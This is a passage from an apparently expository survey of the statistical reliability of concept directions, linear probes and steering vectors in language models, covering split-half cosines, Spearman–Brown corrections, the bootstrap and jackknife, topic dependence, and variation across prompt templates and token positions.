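The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths. An average of ratios isn't generally the ratio of the averages. But if the error is spread over many dimensions, the dot product and the lengths stay close to their averages, and the expected cosine is

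r ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + tr Σ/n)

So r is the share of an estimate's squared length that is signal.

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) checked an equivalent formula by simulation and found that the average cosine was always within 0.0015 of the formula's prediction. Individual cosines can be further from the prediction when there are few dimensions. Their standard deviation was 0.12 with 64 dimensions and an average cosine of 0.16, and 0.014 with 4,096 dimensions and an average of 0.22. On real activations, the formula matched the measured split-half agreement to within 0.001 at all six layers tested, for directions separating harmful from harmless requests in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

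Using 2n pairs halves the error term. Rearranging the formula for r gives tr Σ/n = |μ|²(1 − r)/r, and putting half of this back into the formula gives

r₂ₙ ≈ 2r/(1 + r)

which is the Spearman–Brown formula for doubling a test.

Researchers usually care less about agreement with another team than about closeness to μ. The expected dot product of v and μ is also |μ|², but now only one of the two vectors has been lengthened by error, so

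cos(v, μ) ≈ |μ| / √(|μ|² + tr Σ/n) = √r

Here is the arithmetic for two values of r from separate halves of a dataset. They are close to the lowest (Yoruba) and highest (English) values that Said and colleagues found for native texts when they used the final token.

| | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two halves, r | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Expected cosine between two full samples, 2r/(1 + r) | 0.18 | 0.93 |
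| Cosine of the full-sample direction with μ | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Angle from μ | 65° | 15° |

The weak direction is better than its split-half cosine of 0.10 suggests, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0 with μ. But 82% of its squared length is error.

Neuroscientists use the same expression, √(2r/(1 + r)), to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model of the brain could reach against noisy recordings. A split-half value can be negative by chance, just as an estimated variance component can. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes an estimator that averages 2r/(1 + r) over many random splits and replaces a negative average with zero. Said and colleagues instead leave the corrected value undefined.

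The length of v is a bad guide to its quality, because error makes v longer. Varshney simulated activations with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class. The uncorrected estimate of the distance between the classes was 5.0 standard deviations when the true distance was 3.0, and 4.0 when the true distance was 0.5.

### Reliably different from what?

The formula for r measures signal as distance from the zero vector. A high r therefore means that the positive and negative examples reliably differ in some direction. Other concepts could share most of that direction.

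Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, ran into this problem with Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kuli extracted directions for four emotions from recordings by ten speakers. Two anger directions from separate halves of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between an anger direction from one half and a surprise direction from the other.

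If the claim is that a vector is the anger direction, the object of measurement is the concept, and only the part of the vector that distinguishes anger from other emotions should count as signal. For anger and surprise, that part is about 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 of the squared length, while the error is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. If the surprise vectors agree with each other about as well as the anger vectors do, Eρ² for telling the two emotions apart is roughly 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.13. Sadness was much more distinct, with a difference of 0.58 between its agreement with its own vectors and its similarity to the closest other emotion. The steering results fit this. Sadness was the only emotion Kuli could steer towards fully, and an emotion classifier rated speech steered towards anger or surprise as most likely happy.

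### Shared and uneven errors

The derivation assumes the two estimates have independent errors. If they share examples, e·e′ no longer averages to zero, and part of the error is counted as signal. Kuli estimates that about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from using the same ten voices for all of them.

Said and colleagues found a clearer sign of shared errors by comparing directions from different versions of their texts. If two versions have the same true direction and independent errors, the expected cosine between their estimated directions is √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their full-sample reliabilities. When the originals were compared with texts translated into English and back, the cosine exceeded this value in all 15 comparisons. In one Hausa comparison, it was 0.89 and the expected value was 0.81. This is most likely because each translated text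 kept the peculiarities of its original.

The same calculation can show that a low cosine could be due to noise. For Yoruba in the smallest model, the direction from human translations had a cosine of only 0.06 with the direction from native texts, but the expected value was only 0.08 even if the true directions were identical. The data were too noisy to determine whether the directions differed.

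Shared errors can also inflate the apparent agreement between models. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, and they want to know whether this changes a direction. Varshney extracted a refusal direction before and after compression, using the same prompts. With 8-bit weights, the two directions had a cosine of 0.9999. This was higher than the 0.98 between directions from separate halves of the prompts, because sampling error affected both versions of the model in nearly the same way. With 4-bit weights, the cosine was 0.965, while separate halves within the 4-bit model agreed at 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Varshney therefore concludes that compression rotated the direction. Chhabra and Khalili had earlier reported a cosine of 0.996 for a compressed model, but Varshney notes that this figure can't be interpreted without the number of prompts,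 which they didn't report.

Uneven noise is less of a problem for the formula, since r depends only on the total noise, tr Σ. But if a few dimensions carry most of the noise, individual cosines vary as much as they would in a space with few dimensions. Unevenness matters more when researchers compare whole sets of activations. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) measured how similarly an image model and 16 language models arrange the same scenes. The language models only had captions, which leave out much of a scene, so Kutlu treated the captions as noisy observations and corrected the similarity for their unreliability.

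Kutlu proves that the Spearman–Brown formula understates the benefit of averaging captions unless the covariance of the noise is proportional to that of the signal. On video clips, Kutlu's formula predicted the similarity for 6, 12 and 18 captions from two captions with an average error of at most 0.004, while Spearman–Brown predictions were about 0.01 too low. This understatement doesn't apply to the cosine between two directions, because Kutlu's similarity measure involves the squared size of the noise covariance, part of which shrinks as the inverse square of the number of captions, whereas the squared length of e shrinks only as 1/n.

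The correction changed conclusions about which models were best. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter language model matched the image model better than every 7-billion-parameter model. After correction, the smaller model fell behind the Pythia models on the video data.

Kutlu's method can't correct for habits that all the captioners share, because whatever recurs in every caption counts as part of the scene. A wrapper has the same effect on a direction. If every pair uses the same framings, their contribution becomes part of μ, and adding examples won't reveal it. Even Noël's 0.3749 for different pairs of framings is somewhat too high, because some of the pairs had one framing in common. His breakdown of the variance implies about 0.27 for pairs that share neither. By the square-root rule, a direction from one pair of framings would then have a cosine of about 0.52 with the average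 over all such pairs, however many items the researcher used.

### Why plain cosine can mislead

Even with unlimited data and no error, two directions could have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to their concepts. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole documents. Suppose that each vector consists of a concept part c and a nuisance part z. The dot product is then c·c′ + z·z′. If z has a much larger norm than c, the cosine mostly measures whether the nuisance parts agree. Two unrelated concept directions could have a high cosine just because the positive texts were longer than the negative ones in both datasets.

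Plain cosine can also be too low, because it gives every dimension equal weight, including those in which activations barely vary. Differences in these dimensions have almost no effect on what a probe reports. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix C of the activations on the test data:

cos_C(a, b) = aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa × bᵀCb)

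They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs.

For example, suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. As probes, they would rank most inputs similarly, because nearly all the variation is in the coordinate on which they agree.

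Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, including facts about the world, definitions, events in fiction and lies told to please a user, then tested each probe on the other datasets. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes predicted the AUROC of one probe on the other's data with an R² of 0.98 in a linear fit. For plain cosine, R² was 0.56. Plain cosines were near zero for most pairs of datasets, even where a probe transferred almost perfectly, as when the probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. Ying and colleagues estimate that the data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so the probes' weights could differ in thousands of other dimensions without affecting performance.

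An R² of 0.98 is less surprising given that the measure is a correlation between probes' scores. Each probe separated its own dataset almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlated with its scores would tend to separate that dataset too. Ying and colleagues left a theoretical explanation to future work. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives one, which fits data from eight combinations of model, layer and concept. The theory assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, but the relationship stayed linear on data built to violate this assumption.

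The Mahalanobis cosine has limited practical use for predicting transfer, because it requires a probe trained on the new dataset, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could test the old one directly. It is more useful for estimating reliability. If two probes are trained on separate halves of the examples, their Mahalanobis cosine on a set of inputs is the correlation between two independent measurements of those inputs. Someone who uses a probe to rank replies needs to know this correlation, which may be high even when the plain cosine between the two probes is low.

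It is less suitable for steering, because adding v shifts an activation along every coordinate of v, including those that hardly vary in ordinary text. Even a direction that detects a property well may not steer it well. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues found that steering with a direction that detected falsehoods across all their datasets slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it.

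### Circuits as statistical estimates

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) take a similar view of methods for finding circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, such as completing a date range with a later year. To find a circuit, a researcher replaces the signal on a single connection with the signal from an altered input and records how much the output changes. The researcher averages this effect over many inputs, repeats the process for the other connections and keeps those with the largest effects.

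Méloux and colleagues argue that the average effect over a finite dataset estimates the average over all relevant inputs and alterations. Researchers should therefore report its uncertainty, which they seldom do. The effect of one alteration on one input is an exact number, as a probe score is, but it varies across inputs. In GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when the effect was computed with a popular fast approximation.

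This variation carried over to the circuits. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset (samples of the same size, drawn with replacement) and searched for a circuit using each one. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated datasets gave a higher overlap, 0.790, so some of the instability may come from the bootstrap itself, which leaves out about 37% of the examples each time. Changing the method could change the circuit even more. In one case, a different way of averaging and replacing signals produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical one.

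The argument applies to concept directions, but the numbers don't transfer directly. A circuit search has a cut-off, so a tiny change in a connection's score can remove it from the circuit. A difference of means has no such cut-off, so it should change more smoothly, at least until the researcher picks a single best layer. The experiments also cover only three simple language tasks and one family of approximations.

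Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. A threshold for directions would need a different scale, because all the bootstrap samples share the error of the original dataset. The bootstrap directions have v in common, whose squared length averages |μ|² + tr Σ/n, and resampling adds a further tr Σ/n of noise. If R is the expected cosine between directions from two independent datasets of this size, the expected cosine between two bootstrap directions is about 1/(2 − R). A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an R of 0.75, and a direction made of pure noise would still have a bootstrap cosine of about 0.5.

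## Variation from the choice of examples

Researchers usually have only one set of contrast examples, so they can't directly measure how much the direction would change with another set. Collecting a second set would let them measure this, but it would double the work. Most instead estimate the variation from the examples they have, by splitting them, resampling them or leaving some out.

### Split halves, the bootstrap and the jackknife

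The earlier two-dimensional example had three pairs, with differences (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −4). The direction was the average of these differences, (3, 0).

Split-half agreement is the cosine between the directions computed from two random halves of the examples. A single split may give a high cosine by chance, so researchers average over many splits before applying the Spearman–Brown formula.

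A bootstrap draws pairs with replacement, so in the toy case one resample might contain the first pair twice and the second pair once. That resample gives the direction (3, 2.67), about 42 degrees from the original. Hundreds of resamples show how much the direction varies around the estimated direction rather than the true one.

For a jackknife, the researcher leaves out one pair at a time. This gives (3, −2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). With a large set, such directions barely differ because they share all but one of their examples, so the formula for the standard error scales the differences up:

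SE = √( (m − 1)/m × Σⱼ (T₍₋ⱼ₎ − T̄)² )

Here m is the number of pairs, T₍₋ⱼ₎ is the statistic without pair j, and T̄ is the average of the T₍₋ⱼ₎. For the second coordinate, SE = √(2/3 × (4 + 0 + 4)) = 2.31, the same as the textbook standard error of a mean. The jackknife is more useful for statistics that have no textbook formula for the standard error, such as the split-half cosine.

### Why the variance falls as 1/N

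A concept activation vector is a concept direction that contrasts examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, with randomly chosen examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much this vector changes when someone keeps the concept examples and draws new random ones. For a difference of means, the vector is

β = x̄ − z̄

where x̄ is the average activation on the concept examples and z̄ is the average on N random ones. The concept examples stay the same, so x̄ is a constant and contributes no variance. If the random examples are independent draws with covariance matrix Σ_z, their sum has covariance NΣ_z. Dividing the sum by N divides its covariance by N², which leaves Σ_z/N. The total variance, added up over all coordinates, is therefore

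tr Cov(β) = tr Σ_z / N

This holds exactly for every N. Doubling the random examples halves the total variance and makes the typical error about 29% shorter.

If the n concept examples are also drawn at random, the same argument gives a second variance term, tr Σ_x/n, which adding random examples can't reduce. A concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples on average. With 50 random examples and equal variances in the concept and random sets, adding unlimited random examples would only halve the total variance. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples and found that the vectors became more stable as it grew. They warn that a larger set is no better if its examples represent the concept poorly.

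Wenkmann and Garreau also prove that the variance of logistic regression weights falls as 1/N once N is large, if the weights approach a limit. They computed 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300 and fitted the curve a/N + b to the variance. In one layer of BERT, an older language model, b was practically zero for the difference of means, but for logistic regression a was 4.02 and b was 0.121. At N = 300 the a/N term is only 0.013, so if the fitted curve is right, nearly all the remaining variance was a constant that more random examples would not remove. They recommend that anyone who needs a stable direction use the difference of means, with as many random examples as the budget allows.

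Even when a concept activation vector's direction is stable, results computed from it can vary. These vectors are often used to compute the share of inputs for which a small step along the vector would raise the model's score for a class, such as "zebra". For some inputs the step has almost no effect, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the effect's sign. In most of the experiments, the variance of this share stopped falling as N grew. Averaging the share over s independently built vectors divides its variance by s, so for this purpose it is better to spread the random examples over several vectors than to put them all into one.

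Total variance alone also doesn't measure reliability, because the same error matters more when the true direction μ is short. Two concepts with equally noisy examples can therefore need very different numbers of examples to reach the same reliability.

### Comparisons that reuse the same examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how many pairs a steering vector needs. He used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and took activations from layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, with 25 draws at each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.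 Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 in his other experiments.

These cosines overstate how well two independent samples would agree, because the subset is part of the reference. A subset of all 500 pairs would have a cosine of exactly 1 with the reference, even if the pairs contained nothing but noise. For smaller subsets, the size of the effect follows from the error model in the previous section. Let the subset have n pairs and the reference N. The two errors are no longer independent, and their dot product averages tr Σ/N instead of zero. The expected cosine is then

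cos ≈ √( (|μ|² + tr Σ/N) / (|μ|² + tr Σ/n) )

With no signal, this is √(n/N), or 0.45 for 100 pairs out of 500. For a dataset that just reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs, the formula gives tr Σ ≈ 31|μ|², which determines the expected results of other comparisons.

| Direction from 100 pairs, compared with | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| The 500 pairs that include them | 0.90 |
| 500 other pairs | 0.85 |
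| 100 other pairs | 0.76 |
| The true direction μ | 0.87 |

Similarly, a cosine of 0.95 with 150 pairs implies that vectors from two independent sets of 150 would have a cosine of about 0.86. Braun's vectors are therefore quite close to those that unlimited pairs would give, but another team using its own 100 pairs should expect a cosine nearer 0.76 than 0.9.

Steering vectors converged fastest on the datasets where steering worked best. This makes sense because the pair differences in those datasets point in similar directions, which makes |μ|² large compared with tr Σ. Researchers therefore can't assume that a sample size large enough for an easily steered behaviour will be enough for a difficult one.

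The number of examples used to build a vector may affect how strongly it can steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher steering coefficients and could be scaled further before text quality collapsed. They illustrate this with a single persona, a vegan. They also report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sample grew, as expected if sampling error lengthens the vector. A shorter vector multiplied by the same coefficient changes the activations less, so part of the result may come from the vector's length rather than from a better direction.

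A bootstrap involves the same kind of overlap. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on the 1-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo-2. Each probe had 2,049 parameters but only 32 training pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one. Because the probes might classify well even if their directions were mostly noise, he resampled the pairs 200 times, retrained each probe and compared its direction with the one from all 32 pairs. He considered an average cosine above 0.8 stable. The average was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.8 in nearly all of layers 6 to 15, so he based his main conclusions on the later layers.

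The 0.8 threshold is lenient. For a difference of means, the expected cosine between a bootstrap direction and the full-sample direction is 1/√(2 − R), where R is the expected cosine between directions from two independent samples of the full size. Pure noise (R = 0) would give 0.71, and a value of 0.8 corresponds to an R of only 0.44. This arithmetic is only a rough guide for trained probes, because their weights aren't averages. But a reader who assumes noise would give 0 may greatly overestimate how reliable the directions are.

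### Detection improves before the direction settles

Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from non-overlapping sets of stories for each of their 1,036 concepts. With 8 stories per side, two directions for the same concept had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. The same directions already separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 and the AUROC was at least 0.985.

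The directions can disagree even though detection works, because the error in each direction is spread over thousands of dimensions. When a probe scores a new story, these errors mostly cancel, while the part of the direction that represents the concept contributes consistently. By the square-root rule, a direction with a split-half cosine of 0.43 has a cosine of about 0.66 with the true direction, enough to sort most stories.

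Matching the stories also seems to have reduced the error a lot. If two 8-story directions have a cosine of 0.43, the error formula predicts 0.92 for 128 stories, which agrees with the measurements, and 0.98 for 500. But the measured cosine for 500 stories was 0.994 to 0.995. The likely reason is that Scherbakov and colleagues sampled the two sides separately in the smaller comparisons but kept each story with its counterpart in the larger one, so the characters and situation that the two shared cancelled out. The error variance per story was almost four times smaller in the matched comparison, so by this estimate matching reduced the error as much as collecting nearly four times as many stories would have.

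Some concepts need far more examples than others. "Truthfulness versus lying", "loyalty versus betrayal" and "goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization" were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models tested, so several of the concepts that matter most for safety are also among the hardest to measure. The best simple predictor of slow convergence was similar vocabulary in the stories for a concept's two sides. The concepts converged in nearly the same order in each model (average rank correlation 0.94), so a researcher could use a small model to find out which concepts need more data. The AUROC of 8-story directions also predicted convergence fairly well (rank correlation 0.77 to 0.82), which makes a small pilot study worthwhile.

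### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

The stories above were plentiful and written by language models. Said and colleagues had the more common problem of a small set of human-written examples. Their 25 topics gave 100 sentiment pairs per language. The writers of the Hausa and Yoruba pairs did not see the English ones. The researchers tested AfroLlama, a model published by Jacaranda Health, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

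When choosing layers on their ten selection topics, they excluded any layer where the direction overlapped too much with sentence length. They randomly split the other fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight 100 times and averaged the split-half agreement. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe on the 40 pairs from the selection topics and tested it on the remaining 60. The results are for activations at the final token, with split-half agreement before the slash and probe accuracy after it.

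| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 / 0.983 | 0.703 / 0.767 | 0.101 / 0.625 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 / 1.000 | 0.762 / 0.808 | 0.399 / 0.683 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 / 0.992 | 0.598 / 0.808 | 0.185 / 0.625 |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 / 0.967 | 0.589 / 0.867 | 0.329 / 0.742 |

Every probe was more accurate than chance (0.5), even where the directions hardly agreed. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, the 95% interval for agreement ran from −0.10 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no agreement, while the interval for accuracy was 0.54 to 0.72. An accuracy of 0.625 is modest, though, and accuracy and agreement fall together across languages. The Hausa results are better evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always come with higher agreement, because AfroLlama had the highest accuracy of the four models and the lowest agreement.

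If the agreement of 0.101 for the Yoruba directions is accurate, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that reaching 0.9 would require samples about 80 times as large as the halves, or about 2,400 pairs on 600 topics. English in that model would require about 47 pairs on 12 topics.

Said and colleagues noticed that agreement was lower in languages whose words the models split into more tokens. The average was about 1.1 tokens per word in English, 1.8 to 2.0 in Hausa and 2.6 to 2.9 in Yoruba. They don't claim that the splitting causes the lower agreement. The comparison covers only three languages, which also differ in grammar and in how much text the models were trained on.

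#### Final token or average over tokens

In every model, English and Hausa directions from the final token agreed better than those from the average over all tokens. The advantage ranged from 0.07 to 0.33, and the interval excluded zero for all four English comparisons and two of the Hausa ones. For Yoruba, averaging did better in two models and worse in one, and all three intervals included zero. In the fourth model, AfroLlama, no layer passed the sentence-length check. The final token isn't always better, since Scherbakov and colleagues got their very high agreement by averaging over the tokens of long stories.

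#### Mean differences or probe weights

Said and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes on each half and compared the weights. The mean difference had higher agreement between halves than the probe weights in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and token choice, and the interval for the gap excluded zero in 17. For Hausa in the 12-billion-parameter model, agreement was 0.61 for the mean difference and 0.15 for the probe weights. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose the layers to maximise its agreement and tried only one penalty on large weights. But a gap in this direction should appear anyway with about 30 pairs in thousands of dimensions, because many different sets of weights separate the examples equally well. As with the truthfulness probes of Ying and colleagues, weights with a low cosine may still give similar scores.

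#### How much depends on the division of topics

The choice of the ten topics used to select the layer also matters. Said and colleagues repeated the procedure with twenty divisions of the 25 topics. At the final token, English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer. When they averaged over tokens, this order held in 56 of 65 comparisons.

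The values themselves were much less stable. For Yoruba in the smallest model, agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28, while the English range was 0.83 to 0.89. For Hausa, the main division, used in the table above, happened to give the highest of all twenty values in three of the four models. The median for AfroLlama was 0.48, compared with 0.59 in the table, and the median for the smallest Gemma model was 0.56, compared with 0.70.

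Said and colleagues computed the confidence intervals with a jackknife that left out one topic at a time but kept the layer and the division fixed. For AfroLlama in Hausa, the interval was 0.55 to 0.63, which doesn't include the median over the twenty divisions. An interval that doesn't account for the search for a layer can therefore be far too narrow. The twenty divisions rearrange the same 25 topics, so they aren't independent replications, and new topics could give an even wider range.

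### Examples that are not independent

The 1/N law assumes independent examples. Four complaints about a late bus aren't independent examples of annoyance, because all four carry whatever the model associates with buses. Suppose that a dataset has m topics with k pairs each, and that the difference for pair j on topic i is

dᵢⱼ = μ + tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where tᵢ is what all pairs on the topic share and eᵢⱼ is particular to the pair. If the total variances of these two parts are T and E, the average over all pairs has an expected squared error of

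T/m + E/(mk)

Adding pairs on the same topics shrinks only the second term. Let ρ = T/(T + E) be the share of the variance that comes from topics. Then mk pairs give only as much precision as mk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent pairs.

Suppose there are 24 topics with four pairs each, and |μ|² = 1, T = 12 and E = 24. Then ρ is one third, and the 96 pairs carry as much information as 48 independent ones. A researcher who keeps topics whole puts 12 topics, or 48 pairs, in each half. The squared error of each direction is 12/12 + 24/48 = 1.5, so the expected cosine is 1/2.5 = 0.40. If the researcher instead puts two pairs from every topic in each half, both halves contain all 24 topics. The topic error is 12/24 = 0.5, but it is the same in both halves, so it counts as agreement. The expected cosine rises to (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. The researcher would report nearly twice the agreement from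 the same data, even though the direction was no better. Resampling or leaving out single pairs has a similar effect. Resampling or leaving out whole topics, as Said and colleagues did in their jackknife, avoids this.

Messages by the same author can also be dependent, even across topics. In the study by Said and colleagues, three people per language each wrote a separate block of topics. Splitting the data by whole topics could still put messages by the same person in both halves, and that person's way of sounding annoyed would count as signal. The researchers couldn't measure this effect because their records of who wrote what were incomplete. Their agreement values therefore describe new topics by the same authors, and values for new authors might be lower.

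Scherbakov and colleagues used stories written by two language models, so they could measure the effect of the writer. The median cosine between a direction from one model's stories and a direction from the other's was about 0.87, compared with 0.994 or more between halves that mixed the two. Each direction used 500 stories per side, so sampling error can explain very little of the drop. AUROC on the other model's stories was still at least 0.993, so changing the writer hardly affected detection. If these two models are typical, a direction built from one writer's stories has a cosine of about 0.93 with the average direction over writers, and more stories from that writer won't raise it. Changing the language of the stories had a smaller effect, with a cosine of about 0.95.

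Each request also produced ten pairs of stories, so the 1,000 stories per side came from only 100 requests. If stories from the same request resemble each other and ended up in both halves, the agreement of 0.994 is slightly higher than we should expect even for new stories by the same two models.

Templates increase the number of examples in the same way. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak paired five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it with 20 questions each. This gave them 200 examples from only ten prompts, and adding more questions would not reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

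## Variation from templates, layers and processing choices

Two teams with the same contrast examples can still extract different directions. They may use different prompt templates, record activations at different tokens, pick different layers or train their probes with different settings. Another team can copy most of these choices from a paper, but copying them doesn't show how much the result depends on each one.

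### Seven prompt types

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of presenting the same questions. They used the 36 multiple-choice datasets, the Llama 2 model and the layer from Braun's experiments on sample size.

Their prompts combine three components. Prefilling adds an answer to the end of the question. An instruction tells the model to show the behaviour or its opposite. Five-shot examples are five answered questions placed before the real one, and their answers either all show the behaviour or all show its opposite.

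| Prompt types | Difference between positive and negative | Recorded token |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled only | The answer | The answer |
| Instruction, five-shot, or both | The text before the question | The last token before the answer |
| Prefilled with instruction, five-shot, or both | The answer and the text before the question | The answer |

Braun and colleagues built a steering vector from 250 examples for each dataset and prompt type. The cosine between vectors from different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. It was 0.25 to 0.86 among the four prefilled types and 0.32 to 0.44 among the three others, so values below 0.25 must come from comparing a prefilled type with one that isn't. They suggest these values are low because, just before the answer, the model is computing which answer to give, while at the answer itself it is computing what comes next.

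Sampling error can't explain cosines this low. When Braun and colleagues redrew 200 to 500 examples within one prompt type, the cosine between the resulting vectors was above 0.99. That figure may be too high, because redraws from one dataset can share examples. If a dataset's 100-pair vector only just reaches a cosine of 0.9 with its 500-pair reference, the earlier error formula gives a cosine of about 0.89 between vectors from two separate sets of 250 pairs, which is still higher than any cosine between prompt types. With only 5 to 30 examples, variation within a type was large enough to hide the differences between types.

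The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Every type raised the average logit difference, and datasets that were easy to steer with one type were easy to steer with the others.

### Why different vectors can steer equally well

A steering score measures only one effect of a vector. Let g be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation, which is the direction in which a small change raises the logit difference fastest. Adding λv then changes the logit difference by approximately

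λ g·v

so only the part of v along g matters. Suppose that g = (1, 0, 0) and that two prompt types give the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 1/10, but g·v is 1 for both, so they steer equally well. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two vectors can differ in 4,095 directions perpendicular to g without changing this score. The approximation is rougher for large steering strengths, and g varies between inputs, but similar steering clearly doesn't require similar vectors.

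Prompt type is therefore a large source of variance in the vector's direction but a small one in its average steering effect. The seven types are nearly interchangeable for shifting multiple-choice answers, but not for interpreting the vector itself, for example by comparing it with the vector for another concept. Braun and colleagues tested every vector on the same plain question format in one model, so the parts of the vectors that made no difference there could still affect freely written text.

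### Truth directions under five templates

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used five templates for probes that separate true statements from false ones. They trained logistic regression probes on the final token at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using simple facts, negated facts, counting problems and sums. One template was the bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other four put a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The questions asked whether the statement was correct, whether it was true or false, whether the model could evaluate its truthfulness, and whether the model could evaluate an arithmetic expression.

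In early and middle layers, directions from the bare statement had low cosine similarity with directions from the question templates. For simple facts they were almost perpendicular. But directions from any two question templates were closely aligned, even though the questions were worded differently.

Control experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest that the gap comes mainly from recording the activation when the model is about to answer, rather than from the question. When they kept the question but removed "Answer", the direction became closely aligned with the one from the bare statement. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. When they put an irrelevant sentence ("Green table running bright.") before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the cosine with the bare statement was low in most layers, although not as low as with a real question. The prompt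 types of Braun and colleagues also differ in whether the model is about to answer when the activation is recorded. Since all four question templates end in "Answer:", their close agreement may be due partly to this shared ending.

Noël found that wording mattered much more: the cosine between directions from different pairs of framings was only 0.37. One likely reason is that Poulis and colleagues put the same question around true and false statements, so most of what the question adds to the activations cancels out. In Noël's design, the two framings are the two sides of the contrast, so their wording can't cancel. A study should therefore sample many wordings of any text that defines the contrast. Text that is identical on both sides is still a random facet if the conclusion is meant to cover other templates, but fewer versions may be enough.

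Templates also change how well a probe transfers. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to statements with a question, probes for simple facts lost accuracy sharply at some layers, while probes for sums lost less. But adding a question improved some transfers between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to factual statements without a question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from counting problems instead, so a template that works well for one model and task may work poorly for another.

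### Token position

To steer freely written text, researchers have to summarise a whole reply in one activation, and there is no standard way to do this. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared three ways. They had three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters write replies under system prompts (the opening instructions) that encouraged a behaviour or its opposite. They built vectors from activations averaged over the reply's tokens, taken at the reply's last token, or taken at the prompt's last token. GPT-4o-mini graded the steered replies, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

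Over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the average score at the best layer was 0.95 for the last prompt token, 0.89 for the reply average and 0.71 for the last reply token, compared with 0.35 without steering. Some combinations showed much larger differences. For survival instinct in the Qwen model, the last prompt token scored 0.99, while the reply average scored 0.45, barely above the unsteered model. Each score comes from only 32 test prompts, but the choice of prompts alone can't explain a gap this large.

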